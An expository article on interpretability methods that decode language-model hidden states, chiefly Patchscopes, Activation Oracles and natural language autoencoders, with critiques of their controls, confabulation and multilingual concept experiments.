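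No other readout would easily show this sequence. The logit lens mostly returns nonsense in early layers, and anyone training a probe would have to think of "Great Depression" in advance as a possible label for Alexander. But a state need not contain everything in its description. The layer 1 state may hold little more than the token "Wales", with the target model supplying the rest of the description.

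To check the pattern on more names, Ghandeharioun and colleagues took the 200 most popular and 200 least popular subjects from PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works. They scored each description by how much its wording overlapped with Wikipedia's description. In the Vicuna models, the overlap rose over the first five layers and then slowly declined, and was much lower for the least popular subjects. Hussein and colleagues covered all 40 layers of a model, patched every state into the first layer instead of the matching one, and had another language model rate the descriptions. By their measure, the model usually settles on the right entity before layer 20.

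### Predicting the next token

The token identity prompt can also compete with the logit lens at the lens's own task, recovering the model's next-token prediction from an earlier layer. Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested this on LLaMA2 13B, Vicuna 13B, GPT-J 6B and Pythia 12B, using 2,000 passages from the Pile, a large collection of English text. They cut each passage at a random point and counted how often the readout's top token matched the top token in the model's final output.

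In all four models, the Patchscope matched the model's output more often than the logit lens and the paper's version of the tuned lens from layer 10 upwards. The gain reached 98% in layers 18 to 22. All the readouts did poorly in the first ten layers, where the Patchscope was about level with the logit lens and the tuned lens was slightly ahead.

However, after the patch, the layer 10 state still passes through all the remaining layers, which in a 40-layer model means another 30. A better match therefore shows that those layers can work out the prediction from this one vector, without the rest of the source text, but not that the model had chosen its next word by layer 10. The logit lens skips those layers and shows only what the unembedding matrix can read at layer 10. This may be less than the state contains, but it bears more directly on when the model reached its answer.

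Both the remaining layers and the prompt's examples of repetition help decode the state. In a control on LLaMA2, the researchers replaced the repeated words with padding tokens and kept the state at its original position. This generally did worse than the full prompt. Five other random sets of words gave similar results to the first, especially in the upper layers.

The tuned lens in this comparison also differs slightly from the usual one. Ghandeharioun and colleagues fitted an affine map on 10,000 passages to make its output numerically close to the last layer's vector. According to Pettyjohn and colleagues, developers of trained lenses mostly minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the lens's probabilities are from the model's. Two vectors can be close together and still lead to different top-ranked tokens, so a lens trained on the probabilities might have done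 better.

### Attribute extraction against linear probes

The second comparison was with linear probes, on GPT-J. Each example consists of a subject, a relation and an answer, such as a country, "currency" and the name of the country's currency. The researchers kept only examples that GPT-J got right when prompted in words. For each subject, they found five Wikipedia passages that mention it. They dropped tasks that had fewer than 15 examples or on which the probe failed completely, which left 12 tasks with 1,453 data points. The probe was a logistic regression, which assigns a probability to each possible answer, and they trained one for every layer. The table gives each method's accuracy in per cent, averaged over source layers.

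| Task | Patchscope | Probe | Significantly better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food from country | 63.8 | 5.1 | Patchscope |
| Company CEO | 47.8 | 5.0 | Patchscope |
| Task done by tool | 48.1 | 10.1 | Patchscope |
| Fruit outside colour | 71.0 | 35.5 | Patchscope |
| Country currency | 51.0 | 17.7 | Patchscope |
| Substance phase | 91.9 | 73.8 | Patchscope |
| Product by company | 63.2 | 58.9 | neither |
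| Star constellation | 18.4 | 17.5 | neither |
| Fruit inside colour | 38.0 | 37.4 | neither |
| Position played in sport | 72.2 | 75.9 | neither |
| Professional sport | 46.3 | 53.8 | neither |
| Object superclass | 54.8 | 65.6 | probe |

These scores don't measure the same thing. For a given source layer, Ghandeharioun and colleagues patched the state into every target layer in turn and counted the Patchscope as correct if the right answer appeared in the first 20 tokens of any output, whereas the probe made only one prediction. If each of 32 target layers had an independent 5% chance of mentioning the right answer by luck, at least one would do so 81% of the time. Real target layers tend to produce similar outputs, so the true effect is smaller, but not zero.

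A later test provides some evidence of such lucky hits. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) trained a model on biographies of invented people whose attributes they had shuffled at random. A Patchscope that used the same scoring rule, with a target model that had not been trained on the biographies, found the favourite sport 24% of the time and the favourite board game 27%, but the other four attributes at most 10%. Li and colleagues suspect that there are so few common sports and games that one of the many outputs is likely to name the right one.

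The probe also had very little training data. Six of the 12 tasks had fewer than 40 data points, and the researchers held back a third of them for each round of testing. The tool task had 54 source prompts for 12 possible answers, which leaves about three training examples per answer. A probe can't give an answer that is missing from its training data, which matters most when nearly every subject has its own answer, as with companies and their CEOs. On capital cities, one of the tasks that the main comparison excludes, the probe scored exactly 0, against 61.6% for the Patchscope. The probe failed because it had never seen the correct labels, so its score isn't evidence that the hidden states lack the capital.

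The statistical tests don't resolve these problems. They compare the two methods' accuracy at each layer and count each layer as a separate observation. Neighbouring layers hold very similar states, so there are fewer independent observations than layers, and the differences probably look more certain than they are.

The comparison therefore supports the claim that the state at a subject's last token, removed from its context, is often enough for the model to produce an attribute of that subject. It doesn't establish that Patchscopes read states more accurately than probes do. The CEO result is good evidence for the first claim, because a model is unlikely to guess the right name by chance even in dozens of attempts. The higher score on substance phase is weaker evidence, since most of the answers are probably "solid", "liquid" or "gas".

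The information is usable in the sense defined earlier, because the model's own layers can turn the state into the answer. The model may not have used it in the source run, since a passage that only mentions a company doesn't require the name of its CEO. Ghandeharioun and colleagues also caution that the attribute needn't be stored explicitly in the state. The target layers may retrieve it after identifying the subject.

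The comparison still helps in choosing between the two tools. The Patchscope consistently did better than the probe in early source layers, and nearly all the cases where the probe did better were in later ones. The researchers suggest that by those later layers the state has shifted towards predicting the next token, and the attribute is harder for the model's layers to reach.

### Later results

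The models in these experiments date from 2021 to 2023, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest. Li and colleagues repeated six of the original attribute extraction tasks on two models from 2024. Patchscopes averaged 38% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 27% on Ministral-8B-Instruct, compared with about 52% on GPT-J for the same tasks. The lower scores don't mean that newer models are harder to read, because Li and colleagues patched from only the first 15 layers and didn't embed the subjects in Wikipedia passages. But when the two newer models received the input text and the question in words, with no patched state, they scored 64% and 68%. This is a problem for both the method and the benchmark, because tasks that need only the text can't measure what a hidden state adds.

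Scores fall much further when the target layer is fixed. When Li and colleagues patched Llama's layer 15 into its first layer only, scores on the six tasks averaged about 10% in one set of results and 12% in another. Part of this drop may come from using a pair of layers that nobody had selected as the best. This test is still closer to what a researcher would face with an unfamiliar state, since picking the best of 32 outputs requires already knowing the answer.

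They also trained a probe on more data. They invented 200 people with at most ten possible values for each attribute, trained Llama on their biographies, and used about 2,600 samples from 160 of the people to train the probe. On the other 40 people, the probe came within three percentage points of the Patchscope for country, food and drink. The Patchscope led by 9 points for sport, 23 for board games and 27 for music. Its target model had also learned the biographies this time, and the Patchscope still succeeded if patching into any target layer gave the right answer. Extra attempts help when there are so few possible values, so even this comparison probably makes the Patchscope look better than it is.

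Repeating a measurement can also change the result. Li and colleagues ran their Llama evaluation twice, and the average was 38% with the patches spread across several processors and 49% with the patches run in sequence. That 11-point difference is larger than several of the gaps in the GPT-J table.

### Choosing the target layer

Hussein and colleagues recommend starting with the same layer for source and target. For longer, more open-ended output, they suggest an earlier target layer, which gives the model more layers to process the state. Late target layers tend to work badly because the model is already turning its states into output by then.

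An experiment on two-step questions shows how much the layer matters. Vicuna 13B could name the company that created Visual Basic Script, and it could name Microsoft's CEO, but it often failed when a question combined two such steps. Ghandeharioun and colleagues took the state at the end of "the company that created Visual Basic Script", which should by then stand for Microsoft, and patched it into the end of "The current CEO of". On 46 such questions, accuracy rose from 20% to 50%. Patches into layers 6 to 16 worked best. Patches into later layers probably came after the model had already processed "CEO of".

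The 50% comes from an even more generous rule, which counted a question as solved if any pair of source and target layers gave the right answer. A 40-layer model has 1,600 such pairs. The researchers also chose where to patch based on how they had built the questions. They present the result as a demonstration that rerouting a state can repair an answer, not as a general correction method.

### Leftover placeholders

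A placeholder in the target prompt can still affect later output tokens through its original states after it is patched. A patch at layer 10 replaces the state of "x" at that layer but leaves its states at layers 1 to 9 unchanged. These don't affect the first output token, which the model computes from the patched state upwards. But the model computes every later token from layer 1 upwards, so attention can read the old states of "x".

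Ghandeharioun and colleagues call this placeholder contamination. When they patched states from "Paris Hilton" into the matching layers of Vicuna 13B, the description changed from a type of pasta (after the fragment "ton") to a hotel chain and then, at layers 5 and 6, to a socialite and television personality. At layer 7 it became "Placeholder for a variable or concept", and at layer 10 "x is a placeholder". These later outputs probably describe the letter x while the state still represents Paris Hilton, so they are poor evidence that the model has lost that information.

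The same effect may explain why the overlap with Wikipedia declined after layer 5 in the PopQA experiment. Patching into an early layer leaves fewer of the old states behind, and Hussein and colleagues add that using a late position in the target prompt also reduces the risk. Patching several layers at once might remove the problem, but the 2024 Patchscopes paper left this to future work.

The format of the target prompt can also affect the output. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) used token identity prompts on seven newer models, including Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 1B, to find out what finetuning had taught them. The researchers patched in the average difference between the finetuned and original models' states on the first few tokens of unrelated web text, rather than a state itself. For a version of Qwen2.5 7B finetuned to like cats, the ten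 highest-ranked tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". But the top token, with 95% of the probability, was an arrow, and the pattern in the prompt also has an arrow after each new word.

The top token alone didn't reveal the cats, so the researchers used the top 20 tokens and combined the readings from several identity prompts. They also had a language model choose how much to scale the difference before patching it in. These adjustments make the readings more robust, but they require choices that a plain logit lens doesn't.

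### Patching between models

The source and target models can be different, and a larger model might describe a smaller one's states better than the smaller one can. The identity map usually won't work between different models, because their states may differ in length, and even if they don't, the same coordinate can mean different things in each. The researcher has to learn a map between them from examples, so the method now requires training.

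An affine map can be enough to patch hidden states between models in the same family. Ghandeharioun and colleagues patched states from Vicuna 7B into Vicuna 13B, and from a smaller Pythia into a larger one, with the token identity prompt. For the best pairs of layers, the top token matched the model's own prediction about 70% of the time for Vicuna and 80% for Pythia. With the entity description prompt, Vicuna 13B generally wrote better descriptions from the smaller model's states than the smaller model did, for both popular and rare names. Pythia showed no such benefit. Its 6.9-billion-parameter version wrote better descriptions than the 12-billion one, so using a larger target model doesn't always improve the descriptions.

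Results across families are worse. Li and colleagues learned an affine map from Llama-3.1-8B to Ministral-8B and used it to patch layer 15 into the first layer. Ministral's accuracy on the six attribute tasks ranged from 0% to 14%. When Llama's states were patched back into Llama through the same pair of layers, its accuracy was 4% to 22%, and Ministral did slightly better on two of the tasks. Because both models scored so low, it's unclear whether the map or the choice of layers was poor.

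## Does a Patchscope's answer come from the state or from the reader?

Suppose a researcher takes the hidden state at the word "France" and patches it in place of x in "The capital of x is", and the model completes the sentence with "Paris". The output would be the same whether the state already contained the capital or only identified the country, with the later layers supplying the capital as they would for any prompt that mentions France.

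Ghandeharioun and colleagues, who suggest this prompt, concede that the computation after the patch can add information. They claim only that the answer can be decoded from the state with the help of that computation. This is weaker than saying that the state contains the answer, but it does guarantee something. Because the source prompt reaches the output only through the patched vector, two outputs from the same model and target prompt can differ only if the vectors differ, as long as the model always picks its top-ranked token. In the notation of information theory:

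> I(S; A) ≤ I(S; h)

Here S is the source prompt, h the state and A the answer, and I(S; A) measures how much information the answer contains about the source prompt. The answer can't contain more of this information than the state does. The rest of the answer can come from the weights of the reader, the model that processes the target prompt. Researchers call it confabulation when the reader adds details that the state doesn't support.

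### Controls

Each of these controls replaces the France state with something else and leaves the rest of the target prompt alone.

| Instead of the France state | If the answer is still "Paris" | If the answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| no patch, so the prompt keeps its x | the prompt alone produces the answer | the patch affects the answer |
| a random vector of the same norm (length) | almost any vector would do | the vector's direction matters |
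| the state for "Japan" | the answer isn't specific to France | "Tokyo" means that the state identifies the country |
| the word "France" itself | the task doesn't require a state | the state adds something the reader can't get from the text |
| a France state from a model trained to give Lyon as the capital | the reader probably supplied the capital | "Lyon" means that the state carried it |

The first three controls can't show whether the answer comes from the state or the reader, because a state that only identifies France passes them as well as one that contains "Paris". The Lyon control can, since an unmodified reader could only get "Lyon" from the state. A failure is harder to interpret, because the retrained model may retrieve "Lyon" only in layers after the one the researcher reads.

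Swapping in another state is a more demanding test when the two inputs are similar. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". A description that mentions only the loan of a book fits both sentences and scores zero on the paper's measure. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) keeps the list of candidate answers fixed, swaps the state and checks whether the ranking changes.

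Mismatched states also provide a baseline for readers whose output another network turns back into a vector. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) measures the cosine between the rebuilt vector and the original, and subtracts the average cosine for mismatched pairs (the floor):

> score = (cosine − floor) / (1 − floor)

A cosine of 0.8 sounds high, but with a floor of 0.6 the score is only 0.5.

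### Purple broccoli

A reader can also override the information in the state. *Faithful-Patchscopes* (Gong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) took states from sentences like "Here is a purple broccoli" and patched them into "The color of x is green or purple?". The model often chose green, the usual colour for broccoli in text. Across four models, Patchscopes reported the colour from the source sentence about 19% less often for nouns with a strong usual colour than for nouns without one.

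Picking at random between the two colours would be right half the time. On the nouns with a strong usual colour, the plain Patchscope was right from 23% of the time (Llama 3 8B) to 48% (Qwen3 4B). The states may still encode the colour despite these low scores, because the reader's own bias shifts answers towards the wrong colour.

Gong and colleagues use a prompt without a patch to correct for this preference. They run the target prompt with "broccoli" written out in place of x, and subtract the resulting logits from the patched ones:

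> corrected logit = (1 + α) × patched logit − α × unpatched logit

Suppose the patched prompt gives green a logit of 3 and purple 2, and the unpatched prompt gives them 5 and 1. With α = 1, the corrected logits are 1 for green and 3 for purple. The correction raised accuracy on colours to between 49% and 73%.

The gain is less convincing than it looks, because the main tests use only cases in which the unusual answer is correct. If the patch garbled the state and the reader gave both colours a logit of 2, the corrected logits would be −1 for green and 3 for purple. The method would then be scored as correct for answering purple, even though the state never supplied that colour. Including sources that mention green broccoli alongside the purple ones would help to expose this.

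### Facts the reader never learned

Li and colleagues tested most directly whether readers report anything that the input text doesn't already provide. Besides Patchscopes, they tested LatentQA, which trains the reader. An earlier method, SelfIE, works much like a Patchscope, inserting a state into a model that hasn't been trained to read states. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that such a reader receives inputs unlike those in its training, a problem LatentQA addresses by finetuning the reader on sets of a state, a question and an answer. To make these sets, a proprietary language model writes an instruction for the target model, such as to talk like a pirate, and questions and answers about it. The reader learns to answer the questions from the target model's states.

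This training helped a lot on the six attribute tasks that Li and colleagues had also used for Patchscopes. The LatentQA readers, which received the states at every position instead of one, averaged 64% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 61% on Ministral-8B-Instruct. However, both models did at least as well when given only the text, so the benchmark provides no evidence that LatentQA reads anything beyond the input.

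Li and colleagues also showed how a reader could answer from the text alone. They trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to rebuild an input from its states. They then gave the rebuilt text, without the states, to an ordinary Llama, which also averaged 64%. A reader might do the same internally, by recovering the input and then answering from its own knowledge. Researchers call this text inversion.

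To rule it out, Li and colleagues used their biographies of invented people. The target models had learned these but the readers hadn't, and the prompts gave little more than a name. There were three versions of the data:

- In the original version, the attributes fit the names. The LatentQA reader named the right country 72% of the time, but Llama managed 36% from the text without having learned about any of these people. Names give away a lot.
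- In the shuffled version, this clue is gone. The LatentQA reader scored between 0% and 8% on the six attributes. Its answers matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones that the target model had learned.
- In the fantasy version, the attributes are invented too. Patchscopes and LatentQA both scored 0% on everything.

The fantasy test partly measures spelling, because the reader has to write words it has never seen. The shuffled version uses ordinary foods and sports, so the low LatentQA scores on that version are better evidence that the reader relies on its own associations.

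They then reversed the setup: the reader had learned the fantasy biographies, but the target model hadn't. The reader's answers should have been no better than guesses, but LatentQA was right 12% to 45% of the time and Patchscopes 24% to 50%. Lucky guesses among the few possible values explain some of this, especially for Patchscopes, but probably not LatentQA's 45% on food. The states apparently carried the names, and the reader supplied what it had learned about them.

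### Activation Oracles

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) answered this criticism with more varied training. An Activation Oracle is a copy of the target model with a small set of extra trained weights. It answers questions about the target model's states, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" Its training set of about a million examples combines the LatentQA conversations, yes-or-no questions from seven classification datasets, and a task that asks for the tokens before or after a given state.

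The oracle also receives states differently. A Patchscope overwrites the placeholder's state, whereas Karvonen and colleagues add the new vector v to the placeholder's state h after the second layer, scaled to the same norm:

> h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

They built their own version of the shuffled biographies, with 100 people, and gave the finetuned target models only the sentence "My name is" followed by a name. Untrained readers got about 5% of the attributes right, oracles on three open models got about 14%, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 got 35%. Often only three to five of the 100 people shared a value, so the untrained readers scored close to chance and the oracles well above it. The oracles were never trained on states from a finetuned model, so they can recover some facts that are in neither the text nor their own weights. Most of their answers were still wrong, while the finetuned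 target models answered over 80% of the same kind of questions correctly in words.

Models finetuned to give hints about a word without ever saying it, as in the game Taboo, provide a similar test. Karvonen and colleagues' oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability tool. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gave the same text to three Taboo models made from one base model, and a single reader gave a different answer for each. Text inversion can't explain the differences, because the text was identical.

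Another way to remove the text's contribution is to subtract the original model's state from the finetuned model's state on the same input. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) had a reader describe these differences and recovered the secret word for most of the Taboo models they tried.

The text control has also favoured trained readers. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested tasks such as guessing a writer's native language from an essay in English. The researchers gave Qwen3-8B either the document or a trained reader's descriptions of four to eight states from it. For almost all of 32 phrasings of the question, Qwen3-8B answered more accurately from the descriptions. The descriptions evidently contain something that Qwen3-8B doesn't report from the text when asked. That could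 still be the reader's own inference, because training may have taught it to use clues that the original model doesn't.

### Does training reduce confabulation?

Training makes readers more accurate, but it doesn't reliably stop them from inventing things. Karvonen and colleagues note that their oracle often guesses wrongly and isn't trained to express uncertainty. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found that the released Qwen3 oracles often gave answers too vague to be wrong, and gave confident but false ones when pressed for specifics. In one example from a blog post on the same problem, *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, a model was counting the ways to arrange plates in a circle. The oracle correctly mentioned arrangements, but then described the letters of the word BANANA.

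The training data may encourage this. In around 600,000 of the million examples, the oracle's task is to predict nearby tokens, which rewards plausible text whether or not the state determines it. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) changed the data so that the states contain what the oracle needs to answer and recovering the nearby text isn't enough. This modestly reduced vagueness and confabulation.

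Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared five ways to estimate an oracle's confidence on the secret-word task. Asking the oracle for a number was useless on all four oracles they tested. For free-text answers, the best guide was how often twenty sampled answers agreed. If the researcher could list the possible answers in advance, having the oracle score each one worked even better.

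Training a reader on states from the model under study can even make it worse. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) trained oracles on states from Taboo models and found that they failed to name the secret concept, usually with high confidence. The concept was still there, since an oracle trained on the original model could name it, and a blog post about the study reports that a linear readout could recover it from inside the failing oracle. A trained reader's failure to name a concept is therefore weak evidence that the state lacks it.

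Natural language autoencoders need no questions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe a state in words and another to turn the description back into a vector. Both copies first learn from summaries that Claude wrote of the source texts. After that, the first copy earns a reward for descriptions that let the second rebuild the state accurately:

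> reward = −‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

Here z is the description and ĥ(z) is the vector rebuilt from it. The reconstruction ties the description to the state, but the rate of false claims about the input stayed high and roughly flat during training, even though such claims shouldn't help to rebuild the state. Claims about the general theme were more often true than claims about details. One description of a text on Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text never mentions.

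Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models and found that unsupported claims became more common as the reconstruction improved. For the four autoencoders that Anthropic released, a judging model counted more than 75% of the claims in their descriptions as unsupported or contradicted by the source text. The descriptions were still informative, since the judge used them alone to pick the text's true continuation out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

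One of their examples suggests how both can be true. The source text gives a singer's real surname as Grizzell, and the description has "Gellell" and "Ellzell". Both are wrong but preserve some of the spelling, which may be all the second copy needs. The descriptions can even be mostly nonsense. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders?*, Lek and colleagues started some autoencoders on deliberately bad guesses, such as calling a baking recipe a text about dogs, and these rebuilt the states about as accurately as the normal ones.

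The 75% figure probably overstates how much the descriptions get wrong about the states, because the judge compares them only with the preceding text. In one test, the prompt gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". The description of the state at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit, which a check against the preceding text would have counted as unsupported, but the model then ended the second line with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and adjusted related words in the description, rebuilt the state and steered the model with the difference. This changed the rhyme about half the time, so the description had picked up something the model used to choose the rhyme.

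### The language of the target prompt

The same doubt applies when a readout is in English. Ghandeharioun and colleagues wrote their target prompts in English. Suppose a researcher patches the state at "fleur", from a French text, into "cat->cat; hello->hello; ?", and the output is "flower". The state may favour the English word, or it may contain only the concept, which the reader turns into an English word because the examples are in English.

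The researcher can tell these apart by translating the target prompt, for example into "chat->chat; bonjour->bonjour; ?", and patching in the same state. If the output becomes "fleur", the prompt determined the language. If it remains "flower", the state may favour English, or the reader may default to English whatever the prompt. Replacing the question mark with an ordinary French word would show whether the reader can follow the French pattern at all.

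Comparing source languages as well as prompt languages gives a measure of each effect. In this invented example, the score is the natural logarithm of the probability of "flower" divided by that of "fleur", so positive numbers favour English:

| State taken from | English target prompt | French target prompt |
|---|---|---|
| "flower" in an English text | 4 | −1 |
| "fleur" in a French text | 2 | −3 |

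With only the English prompt, the French state makes "flower" about seven times as probable as "fleur", which looks like an English pivot. With the French prompt, the same state makes "fleur" about twenty times as probable as "flower". Changing the prompt's language shifts the score by 5, and changing the source language shifts it by 2. The state carries some information about language, but the prompt determines which word comes out.

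The experiment needs several source layers. The patching results in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (2024) suggest that the state at the last token of a factual prompt first encodes the relation, such as "capital of", and only later the language of the answer. A state taken before the language is encoded can't offset an English prompt's bias toward English answers.

Trained readers are harder to test this way because they mostly write in English, as *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes, so their choice of words reveals little about the language of the state. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues translated descriptions into French before rebuilding the states from them, and the reconstruction was only slightly worse.

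An English description can still report on another language. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to an English prompt, and the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the first Russian word appeared. The researchers later found a likely cause in the training data, where someone had translated prompts into English but left the replies in the original language.

Prompting a trained reader to name the language avoids the problem of the answer's wording, and Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on language identification, among other tasks. But "French" is the right answer for a French text even if the oracle only recovers the input, so it doesn't show whether the model processes that text by way of English.

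## What does patching show about concepts shared across languages?

If a model has one representation of "flower" that all its languages share, a researcher should be able to change either the concept or the language of the model's answer without changing the other. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) tried both changes on Llama-2-7B with activation patching in *Separating Tongue from Thought*. Their prompts follow the same template as the flower prompt from the earlier logit lens study, which several of these researchers also worked on.

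### A book and a lemon

The source prompt lists five German words with their Italian translations and ends with `Deutsch: "Buch" - Italiano: "`. The target prompt does the same from French to Chinese and ends with `Français: "citron" - 中文: "`. Without a patch, the right answers are "libro" (book) for the first and 柠檬 (lemon) for the second. Dumas and colleagues saved the hidden state at the final quotation mark of the source prompt, copied it to the final quotation mark of the target prompt at the same layer, and let the remaining layers run. They did this at each of the model's 32 layers, numbered from 0 to 31:

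| Layer of the patch | Most probable answer | Concept comes from | Language comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 柠檬 | target prompt | target prompt |
| 12–16 | limone | target prompt | source prompt |
| 16–31 | libro | source prompt | source prompt |

The pattern is an average over 200 pairs of prompts, with 41 source concepts and 38 target concepts. As in the logit lens study, the researchers scored answers by the tokens that could begin them, but they also counted synonyms from BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary. They left out pairs of concepts whose answers share a first token.

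"Limone" is the most informative of these answers. Nothing else in the target run mentions Italian, so by layer 12 the patched state must carry the instruction to answer in Italian. It can't yet carry the concept of a book in a form that affects the output, because the remaining layers still take the concept of a lemon from "citron" in the target prompt. From about layer 16, the state carries the book concept as well. Llama-2 therefore computes the output language before the concept at this position.

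A patch in the first twelve layers (0 to 11) changes nothing. To find out why, the researchers patched in states from prompts with the same layout but random words in random languages, which left nothing to translate. These patches did no harm in those layers either. When the researchers removed the examples from the source prompt, the right answer became less probable from layer 4 onwards. The early state at the quotation mark therefore seems to hold little more than a marker for where the answer goes.

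In Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-1.5-7B, "limone"-type answers are less prominent. Dumas and colleagues take this as a sign that these models compute the language and the concept in overlapping layers, so the clear sequence in the table is partly specific to Llama-2.

### One concept or several?

The table doesn't show how the model represents the concept BOOK. Dumas and colleagues consider two hypotheses. On the first, the model has a single representation of BOOK, independent of language, and turns it into a word in the output language. On the second, it has a separate representation of BOOK for each language and translates each directly into the output language. For ten languages, the second would need ninety translation routes, one for each ordered pair, while the first would need only ten ways of putting a concept into words.

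Before testing these, the researchers looked for the one combination missing from the table, 书 ("book"), which is the source concept in the target language. They moved the patch from the final quotation mark to the word being translated, so that the state at the end of "Buch" replaced the state at the end of "citron". They also replaced the states at every later layer, because the concept reaches the final position over several layers (roughly 16 to 20) and "lemon" could still get there from an unpatched layer. When the replacement began at any layer from 0 to 15, the model answered 书 with high probability. When it began later, the answer stayed 柠檬 ("lemon"), because that concept had already reached the final position.

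Both hypotheses predict this, since a German book can also be translated into Chinese. They differ over what happens when you average the states for one concept across languages. On the first hypothesis, each state is the sum of a concept part and a language part:

> z(BOOK, German) = z(BOOK) + z(German)

The average over several languages then keeps the concept part whole:

> average = z(BOOK) + average of the language parts

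If the concept is entangled with the language, the states have no common part for averaging to preserve, so the model should be unable to translate the concept from their average.

For each concept, Dumas and colleagues averaged the states from prompts with input words in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. When they patched this average into the French-to-Chinese prompt, the probability of the right Chinese word rose. They plot the gain but don't give a number for it. The probability also rose in Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B, Qwen-1.5-7B, Llama-2-70B and Aya-23-8B. Averaging over five German-to-Italian prompts with different examples brought no gain, so the improvement depends on mixing languages. The researchers compare it to a majority vote, because the states from the other languages can outweigh one from a word the model interpreted poorly.

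This result favours the shared concept but is not conclusive, because one of the five input languages is Chinese, the language of the answer. A fifth of the average therefore comes from the word 书 itself, which the model may partly be copying.

An average of entangled states can also remain similar to each of them. The mean of five unrelated vectors of equal length has a cosine of 1/√5, or about 0.45, with each one, whereas two random vectors in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of around 0.02. A model with separate routes from each language to 书 might therefore still get weak evidence for 书 from each of the five states, and together these would also look like a majority vote.

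### Definitions from an averaged state

In another experiment, the model had to write a definition of the averaged concept, so getting one token right was not enough. The target prompt was a short dictionary of a few words and their definitions. Dumas and colleagues patched the averaged state into the last word of the prompt and let the model define it. This is close to the entity description prompt of Ghandeharioun and colleagues, except that the patch covers every layer. Later output tokens therefore have almost nothing of the original word to attend to, which should prevent the placeholder contamination seen in "Paris Hilton".

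A separate model that turns sentences into vectors was used to score each definition by its similarity to BabelNet's definitions. In Llama-2-7B, definitions written from patched states scored about as well as those the model wrote when given the word in text, or better. States averaged over several languages did slightly better than states from one language. Scores were similar whether the states came from translation prompts or from other definition prompts, so the model seems to build similar concept states for both tasks. The results held for other models, including Aya-23-8B and Gemma-2-2B. The score is coarse, though, and a definition of "magazine" would probably do fairly well for "book".

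### The Patchscope and the logit lens

Dumas and colleagues also read the German-to-Italian states with a Patchscope. They patched the state at the final quotation mark of 38 source prompts into an identity prompt (`king king`, `1135 1135`, `hello hello`, `?`). From layer 16, the model produced the concept in Italian. This matches the first experiment, where "libro" also took over at about layer 16.

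The words in the identity prompt are English, so a state that carried no language information would probably have produced "book", as in the invented "fleur" example. Here the language information in the state overrode the English prompt.

In tests by Wendler and colleagues on prompts of this kind, the logit lens showed English first for all four of their main output languages. They didn't test Italian, but for much of the second half of the network, the lens is likely to show "book" where the Patchscope returns "libro".

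The two readings are compatible. The state has carried the instruction to answer in Italian since about layer 12. After a patch at layer 16, it passes through fifteen more layers that can act on that instruction, while the logit lens skips those layers. The Patchscope can therefore answer in Italian even if the state was closer to English when the researchers copied it.

*How Do Llamas Process Multilingual Text?* (Dumas, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024), a workshop version of the same work, describes the logit lens analysis as purely observational. Patching, by contrast, tests what the later layers use. When the researchers replace the states at "citron", the answer changes from lemon to book but stays in Chinese, so the later layers must have used the concept in those states.

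### When do shared concepts appear in training?

In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) examined whether a model first learns each language separately and merges the concepts later. They used 26 checkpoints of EuroLLM-1.7B, a small European multilingual model, saved throughout its training on four trillion tokens. They repeated the averaging experiment on 256 pairs of nouns, with answers in English, Russian or Chinese.

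Their design removes the copying problem in Dumas and colleagues' experiment, because the languages of the target prompt never contribute to the average. For a French-to-English target, for example, they averaged over all 42 ordered pairs of seven other languages. When the answer is in Chinese, the average still includes Cantonese, which shares many written words with Chinese, so the Russian and English results rule out copying more clearly. They also scored the whole word rather than only its first token, since "organ" and "organizer" may begin with the same token.

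At most stages of training and for most language pairs, the model translated the averaged concept at least as accurately as the unpatched word. Many outputs from the first two checkpoints were gibberish, but there was no long period when the model could translate words and not averaged concepts. Körner and colleagues conclude that shared concepts emerge early and that the model keeps refining them.

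Two larger models gave similar results when the answer was in English. Apertus-8B, whose training data covers 1,811 languages, could translate averaged concepts at its first public checkpoint, though it had already trained on 210 billion tokens by then. OLMo-2-7B, trained on a mainly English corpus that probably contains some other languages by accident, improved more gradually.

### Better translations, or different ones?

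Native speakers then labeled the patched translations, and their labels suggest that the gain from averaging comes partly from selecting the expected meaning of ambiguous words rather than from better translation. French "avocat" means both "lawyer" and "avocado". Without a patch, EuroLLM sometimes translated it as "avocado", but with the averaged state it gave the expected "attorney". Its translation of Spanish "mañana" changed from "morning" to "tomorrow". Most other languages have separate words for these meanings, so averaging keeps only the meaning intended in the test set.

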